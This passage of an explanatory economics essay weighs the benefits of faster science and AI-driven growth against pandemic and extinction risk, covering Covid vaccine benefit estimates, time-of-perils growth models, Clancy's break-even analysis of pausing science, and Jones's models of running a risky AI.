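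A European study that Ioannidis and colleagues cite suggests a number in between. It estimates that vaccines saved 1.6 million lives in 34 countries and territories by March 2023, about 640,000 of them before Omicron. The pre-Omicron figure is more than half of Ioannidis and colleagues' early figure for the whole world, but about a seventh of Watson and colleagues' lower figure for a larger group of European countries. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes another estimate, covering 141 countries. Several million deaths prevented in the first year would fit this evidence better than either 1 million or 20 million.

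The estimates differ even more in years of life saved. Benjamin and colleagues convert Watson and colleagues' results into 353 million years, or about 18 for each death prevented. Ioannidis and colleagues get 14.8 million years, or about 6 per death prevented, because they assume that the people saved had half the usual life expectancy for their age, and 90 per cent of those people were over 60.

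### The value of a month

Dividing Watson and colleagues' higher figure by twelve gives 1.65 million deaths prevented per month, and Ioannidis and colleagues' early figure gives about 90,000. These averages are only a rough guide to how many deaths a month's delay would have caused, because that number depends on the month. Vaccines saved few lives in early 2021, when few people had received them, but many during India's Delta wave that spring.

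The averages can stand in for L in the inequality above. Suppose that a pandemic would kill 20 million people, that it has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year under a research ban, and that the ban delays the vaccine by three months. To save lives on balance, the ban must have lowered the yearly chance by about 0.5 percentage points if each month of delay causes 1.65 million deaths, but by only about 0.03 points if it causes 90,000.

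Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the vaccines cost $79.4 billion to develop, make and deliver. Using Watson and colleagues' excess-death model, they value the first year's benefits at $6.4 trillion to $64.3 trillion. The higher figure uses the value of a statistical life, adjusted for each country's income. The lower one values each quality-adjusted life year at what a health service would have to spend to gain one in another way. The average monthly benefit was therefore between $540 billion and $5.4 trillion, and even the lower figure is almost seven times the cost of the whole programme.

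Under Benjamin and colleagues' lower method, a year of life is worth about $15,500. At that rate, the 14.8 million years of life that Ioannidis and colleagues count would be worth about $230 billion, still nearly three times the first year's costs of $79.4 billion. However, some of those years came from later doses, which that cost figure does not cover. Benjamin and colleagues also leave out the benefit of ending lockdowns sooner, which may have been very large.

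They exclude the cost of basic research before the pandemic, because that money had already been spent by 2020. A government deciding in 1995 whether to fund or forbid the research would have had to include that cost. Even with $100 billion added for it, the benefits would be about 36 times the total cost at the lower valuation.

More doses would also have saved lives in countries that were still waiting for them. Watson and colleagues estimate that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of fully vaccinating 40 per cent of its eligible population by the end of 2021. In the poorest countries, meeting that target would have more than doubled the number of lives saved. Putting a money value on lives can hide this loss. The study that CIDRAP describes found that sharing doses equally would have saved 3.03 million lives instead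 of 2.4 million, but it valued a statistical life at $9.4 million in Switzerland and $60,000 in Afghanistan.

### The cancelled mRNA projects

In August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced the end of 22 federal projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. He argued that these vaccines protect poorly against upper airway infections, and that the government should support vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad called the decision a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives at risk.

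Kennedy was right that the vaccines give limited protection against infection, which Ioannidis and colleagues describe as modest and very short-lived. But the vaccines saved lives mostly by preventing severe illness, and mRNA's main advantage in a pandemic is that designers can adapt it to a new virus within days.

The cancellation saved $500 million. If a one-month vaccine delay in the next pandemic would cost $540 billion, the expected loss exceeds that saving once there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cancellation causes such a delay. With Ioannidis and colleagues' figures for early deaths and years of life, the delay would cost about $8 billion, and the chance would have to be about 6 per cent. Discounting would raise both thresholds if the next pandemic is decades away. Companies and other governments may continue the work, which would make a delay less likely.

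Companies did continue, although regulators added to the uncertainty. Early in 2026 the FDA refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, one of the two main makers of mRNA vaccines, but it later reversed its decision. *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that agency scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data before an advisory meeting in June. The advisers still supported the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

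The government still pays for some other defences against pandemics. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a competition to develop drugs that each work against several related viruses. The health department expanded the competition to $150 million in August 2026. Such drugs could treat patients before a vaccine exists, but the nine winners so far are at an early stage of research.

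### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Vaccines are one case of a more general argument that technological progress can reduce the risks it creates. Aschenbrenner set it out in a 2020 draft, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed it further. Their subject is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In their simplest model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is

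S = exp(−∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA)

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The integral adds up the risk at each level of technology, multiplied by the time spent there. If the world has to pass through a century with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 10 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the same stage lasts 50 years and the total is about 5 per cent. Stopping for good at a dangerous level is the worst choice in this model. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 700 years and keeps rising towards certainty.

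This argument works only if the danger eventually passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason why it might. Society can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for disease detection. Consumption is C = A × x, where x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and the yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant. Better technology raises the risk and greater sacrifice lowers it. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so a society that spent all its new wealth on safety could reduce the risk without becoming poorer.

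As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At first they spend everything on consumption, but later they give up a growing share of it for safety. The yearly risk to humanity therefore rises and then falls. The early period is a time of perils, when people can already cause mass death and defences have not caught up. How fast the risk falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Economists often estimate it to be between 1 and 2.

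In their example, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The current yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and starts to fall in about 25 years. These values give humanity about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt at today's level would lower it by about 0.6 points. Both effects are small for people alive now, but they could outweigh any change in income on the longtermist view, which gives heavy weight to the many people who may live in the far future.

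### When faster growth raises the risk

The first model assumes that existing technologies cause the risk, as stockpiles of nuclear weapons do, but the danger may instead come from trying out new ones. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's online summary of the first draft, objected that halting growth might then bring the risk close to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a complete halt is safest in this case. If progress continues, the effect of speed depends on whether discoveries are more dangerous when they come close together. Speed doesn't change the total risk if each discovery carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows, but going faster raises the total if regulators cannot keep up with several discoveries at once.

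The second model also assumes that governments spend more on safety as it becomes more worthwhile, though they need not care much about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an argument by Shulman and Thornley that governments fall far short of this today. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider cases in which poor coordination between countries, or recognising the risk too late, prevents the shift towards safety. In those cases, a richer world would have more dangerous technology without the precautions the model assumes.

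Dangerous technology may also advance faster than defences, even if governments do their best. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results apply when all technologies speed up together, and they give an example of what can happen otherwise. Suppose that the yearly risk is A × (1 + t)^−2, where A is the level of dangerous technology and the second factor represents defences that improve on a fixed schedule over time t. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk is finite and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If A speeds up to (1 + t)^1.5 and the defences do not speed up, that chance falls to zero.

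The Covid vaccines were the fastest in history, but they may not have been fast enough for a deliberate attack. By Watson and colleagues' figures, 18 million people had died by the end of the first year of vaccination, and fewer than 4 per cent of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated. An attacker could release several viruses at once, and defenders would have to develop, test and deliver a vaccine for each. If research makes attacks easier every year but vaccines still take most of a year, faster progress in both fields could leave people in greater danger.

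*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the argument, concludes more cautiously that some positive rate of technological growth usually minimises the total risk, and that this rate may be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to trade wealth against safety.

### Speeding up defence first

If the danger is that offensive technology advances faster than defensive technology, governments could try to speed up protective technology and slow down dangerous technology, a proposal called differential technological development. A safer technology can replace a risky one, as wind power can replace coal, or protect people from it, as a vaccine does. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, suggests that governments use the idea when they fund research and regulate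 technology, especially in synthetic biology and AI. Its working paper version cites climate policy as a precedent, because governments have promoted low-emission technologies ahead of more polluting ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well reduce the risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

The main difficulty is that protective and dangerous technologies often rest on the same knowledge. Learning how a virus enters human cells helps people block it, but may also help others make it spread. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them for more than a few years, or perhaps a decade. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) replies that a few years could be very valuable if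 advanced AI is coming soon. Even a short delay would help if defenders used the time to prepare.

Much of the preparation needs no dangerous knowledge. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the genome, so testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the following eleven months. Governments could shorten those stages by keeping factories and trial networks ready, and could limit the spread of a new disease in the meantime by monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air. More than half of the $79.4 billion in Benjamin and colleagues' estimate was for advance government orders, which let companies start large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

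## A one-year pause in science weighed against engineered pandemics

Faster scientific progress may make the world safer or more dangerous. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calculates the break-even risk for engineered viruses, which is how much danger faster progress must add before slowing it is worthwhile. Clancy, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that the benefit of faster science had at first seemed too obvious to question.

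The calculation compares the world as it is with one that stops basic research for a year. Companies would go on developing products from existing knowledge, so the pause reduces growth less than the halt to all research that Jones and Summers considered. The danger is that science will one day let small groups, or even individuals, design viruses deadlier than any in nature. Clancy's time of perils, which covers only biological threats, begins at that point and is a period when everyone's yearly risk of death is higher by an amount d. The pause delays this danger by a year, along with everything else science would have brought.

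### A parent, a child and a grandchild

Clancy begins with a parent whose child will be born on the day the time of perils starts. Pausing science for a year would delay the start of the perils by a year. Without the pause, the child spends one more year at risk d. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so two lives are lost. If U is the welfare of a whole life, the expected loss from the year of science is 2dU.

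The benefits of science arrive so slowly that only the grandchild enjoys them. If a year of science raises lifetime welfare by a share x through income and y through health, the grandchild gains about (x + y)U. The costs and benefits are equal when

2d = x + y

To estimate x, Clancy assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income and that a year of healthy life is worth two units of welfare, so a year of healthy life is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year. A year of science makes people 0.25 per cent richer from then on. That adds 0.0025 units to each year of life, or 0.125 per cent of its value.

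World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56 per cent of that rise, or about 0.19 years, so y is 0.261 per cent of a lifetime. Adding x and y and dividing by two gives a break-even risk of about 0.2 per cent a year. Halving both benefits would lower that to 0.1 per cent, and doubling them would raise it to 0.4 per cent.

The result also depends on how far ahead the parent looks. If the parent cares about a great-grandchild too, the danger threatens three lives and science benefits two of them, so the break-even rises to 0.26 per cent. It approaches 0.39 per cent as more generations are added. A parent who cared only about the child would pause science at any level of risk, because the child gets none of the benefits.

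### From one family to the whole world

The full model covers the world's 8 billion people and their descendants, and in it the danger arrives long before the benefits. The time of perils begins about 15 years after 2023, and an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks. The benefits of a year of science take 74 years to reach the average person. Clancy starts with the usual lag of about 20 years between academic research and its use in industry, then adds 54 years for new technology to spread beyond rich countries, which is roughly how far average world income and life expectancy lag behind those of the leading scientific countries.

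Clancy calculates the income loss from estimates of how much new technology depends on science. Inventions that draw directly on scientific papers account for about 30 per cent of the value of technological progress, and those that draw on science indirectly account for another 50 per cent. Clancy guesses that a pause would cut the first part by half and the second by a fifth. Together these cuts would reduce technological progress by a quarter for one year, from 1 per cent growth to 0.75 per cent.

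The model also includes a 2 per cent chance each year that past trends stop applying. This combines a 1.6 per cent chance that AI transforms society, a 0.3 per cent chance of some other major economic break and a 0.08 per cent chance of extinction from causes other than AI. Clancy assumes at first that a pause doesn't affect what happens after such a change, so the 2 per cent works like a discount rate. This gives a 74 per cent chance that past trends still apply when the danger begins, but only a 22 per cent chance that they still apply when the benefits arrive.

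Clancy calculates the result with two models. In the simple model, a pause permanently slows population growth, so the loss includes people who are never born. The detailed model holds births at 130 million a year and assumes that further gains in life expectancy become harder to achieve. In that model, a pause reduces welfare only through lower incomes and earlier deaths.

The break-even risk is 0.1545 per cent a year in the simple model and 0.1315 per cent in the detailed one. In a population of 8 billion, that is about 12 million and 11 million additional deaths a year. Science is worth much less in the detailed model, but the break-even risk is only slightly lower because a pause also achieves less. The delay helps only people alive during the extra safe year, because later generations live their whole lives in the time of perils either way.

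The break-even depends little on when the danger begins. In the simple model, it would fall only to 0.132 per cent if the danger would start next year unless science paused immediately. If the extra year of science also produced better defences that reduced the yearly danger by 0.26 per cent of its level, the break-even would rise to 0.18 per cent.

Clancy's earlier summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, gives break-evens of 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. The May 2024 version of the study replaced them with the lower figures used here.

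### How forecasts become a yearly risk of death

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which about 170 people forecast and debated threats to humanity in 2022. They included 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 14 experts in biosecurity. After months of discussion, the two groups still gave very different median chances that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period:

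| By the end of | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

Some forecasters may have given a low figure for 2100 because they expected AI to transform the world before then. Clancy therefore calculated the chance of a pandemic if the world stays on its present course, which raises the experts' figure for 2100 to 14.6 per cent. The next step converts a chance P over n years into a yearly chance:

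yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For the experts, this gives a yearly chance of 0.18 per cent until 2030. To match their much higher forecast for 2050, Clancy assumed that the chance jumps to 0.58 per cent in 2037. The superforecasters' figures fit a jump from 0.04 to 0.08 per cent in 2038.

The last step estimates how many people would die. Clancy assumed that pandemics killing between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity kill 2 per cent on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20 per cent. The experts' yearly risk of death in the time of perils is then

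0.49% × 2% + 0.067% × 20% + 0.0228% × 100% = 0.046%

Subtracting the present risk of 0.0075 per cent leaves an increase of 0.0385 per cent, or about 3.1 million deaths a year. The same steps give an increase of 0.0021 per cent for the superforecasters, or about 170,000 deaths a year. These are averages over many years without a pandemic and a few with very high death tolls.

The table shows the value of a dollar spent on science, compared with giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year:

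| Added yearly risk of death | Simple model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters, 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Experts, 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

Even the risk forecast by the experts is less than a third of the lower break-even, so by either group's forecasts a pause would do more harm than good, counting only deaths. Only a large error in the forecasts would change that, but such errors are possible with events this rare. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Nobody knows whether superforecasters and experts would be as sensitive to the wording.

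### What extinction adds

About half of the experts' 0.046 per cent comes from extinction, which would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future lives. The calculation so far has left out the value of that lost future.

Clancy measures that future in years of present world welfare, where one year means 8 billion people living for a year as they do now. The break-even value of the future is approximately

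value of a year of science ÷ yearly risk of extinction

In the detailed model with the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of present world welfare, or 11 days. Dividing that by their estimate of extinction risk, 0.00016 per cent a year, gives about 19,000 years of present world welfare. If the future is worth more than that, the pause is worthwhile.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
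|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of extinction in the time of perils | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Break-even value of the future, simple model | 90,964 years | 472 years |
| Break-even value of the future, detailed model | 18,967 years | 95 years |

If humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years with its present population and welfare, that future is worth more than twice the higher threshold by the experts' figures, so science should pause. By the superforecasters' figures, it is worth about a nineteenth of the lower threshold, so science should continue. The answer therefore depends on which forecasters are used for anyone who expects humanity to last for centuries or a few thousand years. Someone who expects it to last a million years would favor a pause under either set of figures.

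Clancy cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought that about 10 billion people would live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If those people were ten times as rich as people today, each of their years would count for about 2.2 present years, and a 10,000-year future could justify a pause even by the superforecasters' figures. A small chance that humanity settles the galaxy would matter far more, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a billion times as many people living for a billion years is worth a million years of present welfare.

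The gap between the two groups is also widest for extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01 per cent, while the experts' was 1 per cent. Some researchers think even the experts' range is too high. In his series *Exaggerating the risks*, David Thorstad notes that many leading effective altruists put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at 1.0 to 3.3 per cent, and argues that these estimates are somewhat too high.

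### Discounting people who may never live

Discounting can make even an endless future worth only a few decades of present welfare. Clancy calculates that a future with a constant population and 1 per cent income growth is worth 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and 18,967 years at about 0.05 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, a rate used in another Open Philanthropy report, the same future is worth about 1,750 years, which is above both of the experts' thresholds but below both of the superforecasters'.

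Readers of *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* argued about whether any such rate makes sense for extinction. One commenter, Habryka, objected that even 1 per cent a year makes people 10,000 years from now practically worthless, and implies that people 10,000 years ago should have given up all of present civilisation for a slightly better meal. Habryka suggested a rate that falls over time, for example from 1 per cent in the next few years to 0.01 per cent in the distant future.

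Others replied that discounting reflects how little anyone can know about the distant future, and that people 10,000 years ago had no way to make such a choice. Uncertainty is a good reason to discount the effects of an ordinary policy, which may fade or change direction, but a weaker reason to discount extinction, which is fairly certain to be permanent.

The part of a discount rate that accounts for rising incomes also does not apply to this calculation, because richer people lose at least as much from extinction as poorer people do. One commenter made this point by quoting the philosopher Toby Ord.

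The best reason to discount the loss is that humanity might die out from something else. If a pandemic wiped out humanity a century before a nuclear war would have, only that century would be lost. At Clancy's 0.08 per cent yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, the future would be worth about 9,000 years of present welfare, or 1,250 years if incomes stopped growing. With either figure, a pause is again better if the experts are right, and continued science is better if the superforecasters are.

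Another objection is that the method counts each additional life as an additional good, so a future with twice as many people is worth twice as much. One commenter thought that few philosophers or members of the public share that view. Someone who rejects it could still want to prevent extinction, but would need another way to weigh that against the benefits of science.

### Why Clancy still favours faster science

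A pause can delay the danger only if the danger depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Biologists may already have published everything an attacker needs, and advances in AI may make that knowledge usable whether or not basic research continues. In that case the pause delays only the benefits, so no level of danger short of certain death would justify it. By the experts' figures, a dollar spent on science would be worth 305 times the cash gift in the simple model, up from 239.

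Clancy also trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the tournament participants who best predicted others' answers were less worried about extinction. The fifth of superforecasters who did best on this measure put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent.

General pessimism may also have influenced the forecasts. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01 per cent among the least worried third. The risk from asteroids doesn't depend on AI, so this looks like a difference in temperament. Clancy thinks pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophes, while superforecasters regularly find out when they have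 been too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The experts have little track record. In an earlier project, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, but apparently only one occurred. Even a forecaster who is right about small attacks could be wrong about extinction, for which there is no track record.

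Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at three in four. Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50 per cent chance that the danger needs no further discoveries, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period. The chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. Clancy concludes that faster science is probably good, and that governments and donors should treat speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals.

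A 6 per cent chance of being wrong is not enough to rule out a pause if the mistake could end humanity. Clancy acknowledges this but declines to multiply the probabilities by the value of the future, out of distrust for models that go so far beyond experience. Combining a 6 per cent weight on the experts' extinction risk with the much smaller risk from the superforecasters' figures gives about 0.0015 per cent a year. At that risk, a pause is worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare in the detailed model, or 10,000 in the simple one. Both thresholds would be higher if the calculation included the chance that faster science would reduce the risk of extinction. Still, someone who accepts all of Clancy's probabilities could favour a pause if they expect humanity to last long enough.

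The Unjournal, which pays experts to review research publicly, commissioned evaluations of the study. The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* lists the evaluators' three main criticisms: the study neglects the risks of AI while counting all the benefits of science, does not treat or justify its discount rate consistently, and gives unconvincing reasons for preferring superforecasters. Clancy had left out AI risk because companies, not universities, drive most AI progress. That is a reasonable limit for a study of basic research, but AI also affects how dangerous biology becomes and how long past trends will continue.

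### Newer forecasts that take AI into account

The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT. In summer 2025 a non-profit called Active Site tested whether AI models could help beginners with laboratory work involved in rebuilding a virus. It gave 153 beginners eight weeks and minimal instructions. Of those who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2 per cent completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

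Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27 per cent. Superforecasters came closest, at 16 per cent, while virologists expected 40 per cent. This somewhat supports Clancy's preference for superforecasters, although it is only one result from small groups.

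The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3 per cent before they saw the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median would rise to 0.7 per cent. The original result is weak evidence about current AI models, which are much more capable than those tested, or about trained biologists who use them.

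These forecasts cannot replace the tournament's, because an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is 800 times smaller than one that kills 1 per cent of humanity. But they can show roughly how much AI might change the result. If every biological risk in Clancy's model increased in proportion to the forecast rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, the added yearly risk of death would be about 0.005 per cent by the superforecasters' figures and 0.09 per cent by the experts'. Both are still below the break-even of 0.13 per cent. By the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth 8,000 to 39,000 years of present welfare to justify a pause, instead of 19,000 to 91,000.

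The two groups may also disagree less than they did in 2022. In a comment on *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, wrote that superforecasters and experts have tended to hold relatively similar views on biological risks from AI. They could agree about AI's effect on outbreaks and still disagree about extinction.

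AI has a larger effect on the result through the chance that past trends stop applying. Clancy's 1.6 per cent a year for transformative AI comes from a panel whose members put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 per cent. The top of that range would raise the total from 2 to 3.3 per cent a year, and the rapid progress since then makes higher figures easier to defend. Putting them into the simple model gives the following break-evens:

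| Yearly chance that past trends stop applying | Break-even increase in yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15% |
| 3% | 0.06% |
| 4% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.014% |

If the chance of the world leaving its present course reaches somewhere between 3 and 4 per cent a year, the break-even falls below the experts' estimate of 0.0385 per cent, and a pause becomes worthwhile on deaths alone. At about 8 per cent, the break-even falls below the superforecasters' estimate too. This happens because the danger begins well before the benefits arrive. At 5 per cent a year, there is a 46 per cent chance that the world is still on its present course when the danger begins, but only a 2 per cent chance when the benefits arrive 74 years from now. On the superforecasters' figures, the extinction threshold also falls, from 91,000 years of present welfare to about 1,000.

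Much of this shift towards a pause comes from assuming that nobody benefits for 74 years. People in rich countries would benefit much sooner, and AI could shorten the wait for everyone else. If the benefits reached the whole world after 20 years, the break-even at a 5 per cent yearly chance would return to about 0.15 per cent. AI also makes it more likely that attackers could use what biologists have already published. If they can, a pause in basic research would come too late to delay the danger.

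## How much growth to give up for a lower risk of extinction

Clancy left out the danger from AI itself, although AI could bring both much faster growth and a catastrophe. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones used AI as an example to ask how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify. In 2025, he asked how much to spend on making AI safer.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

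Suppose that a society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. After T years the society switches it off, and consumption stays at the level it has reached. To keep the calculation simple, Jones assumes that there is no growth without the AI, and that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Each person's expected welfare is then proportional to

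e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival, c₀ is present consumption, and u(c) is the welfare from a year of consuming c. Death counts as zero. One more year with the AI raises consumption by a share g but adds a chance δ of losing everything, so it is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar, so v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The society should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they affect the gain and the loss equally.

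A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American who consumes $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6 today. If the AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, the society should stop using it when v reaches 10. How rich people are by then depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to rise by 4 and reach 10. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so v reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times what it is today.

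| γ | Increase in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

At a γ of 1.5, the middle of the usual range, the same rule gives about 8 years and a total risk of 8 per cent.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The cutoff is a risk of about 1.7 per cent a year. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that cutoff.

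Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) drops the assumption that growth stops without AI. If consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, the best running time for γ just above 1 falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 to 14 per cent. The rule also treats a world without AI as perfectly safe, an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise in models of this kind.

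People would also disagree about when to stop. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones writes that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person, who would share the risk.

### Why richer people want more safety

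If an American's consumption doubles to $80,000, the value of a year of life rises from about $240,000 to $535,000 when γ is 1, and to more than $1 million when γ is 2. In both cases this value rises faster than consumption, so richer people will give up a larger share of their income for safety.

Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), used this mechanism to explain why health care's share of American spending rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. Someone with two cars gains little from a third, but an extra year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything else. They projected that the best share to spend on health would probably exceed 30 per cent by the middle of this century. Expensive new treatments and generous insurance could also explain the past increase. Hall and Jones reply that the share rose in almost every rich country,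 despite different insurance systems, and that nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists. Their projection depends on medicine continuing to lengthen life, and if nobody could live past 100, health spending would eventually stop rising.

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, extended the argument to technologies that kill people. An early draft, Jones (2010), compares growth to Russian roulette because most new ideas are beneficial but a few could kill a great many people. In its simplest model, faster growth means more deaths, and a society with a γ of 1 or more eventually chooses to stop growing. In a fuller model, scientists can work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. Growth in consumption slows, for example from 4 to 1 per cent a year, but does not stop.

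American research has shifted in this direction. Health's share of research and development rose from about 7 per cent in 1960 to more than 25 per cent in 2006, according to an NBER research summary (2013). That fits the theory, though it could also mean that biology offered better opportunities than other fields.

### A technology that also lengthens life

An AI that can speed up growth fivefold might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones supposes that the AI stays on permanently and that the whole risk of extinction comes when society switches it on. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

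| What the AI achieves | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, the welfare a person can get from a year of consumption has a ceiling, and Americans are already close to it. At a γ of 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of present consumption for each person alive. Growth of 10 per cent raises that to 341.7, and unlimited consumption raises it only to 350. The highest acceptable extinction risk for the AI that brings 10 per cent growth is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. If the AI also halves the death rate, the value of the future rises to 458, because this adds years of life, which have no ceiling. The highest acceptable risk is then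 1 − 325/458, or 29 per cent.

Longer lives could therefore change whether the risk is worth taking. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At a γ of 2, either risk is too high if AI only makes people rich, but well below the acceptable limit if it also doubles their lifespan.

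The 29 per cent does not depend on future generations, since the formula gives the same answer if nobody else is ever born and people discount their own future by 1 per cent a year. The acceptable risk falls to about 20 per cent if medical research without AI would also halve the death rate, but 50 years later than AI would. A life expectancy of 200 is also a very large gain, since Ashwin and colleagues found that eliminating all ageing-related diseases would raise the average only to a little over 90.

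Using a much lower discount rate gives more weight to the distant future. With a γ of 2, this lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk for unlimited consumption from 7 to 3 per cent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if the death rate halves. Much of that rise comes from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die, and counts every additional person in full. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* shows that if AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 per cent when additional people count in full, but 36 or 8 per cent when each addition to a larger population counts for less.

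### From $10 million per life to a share of GDP

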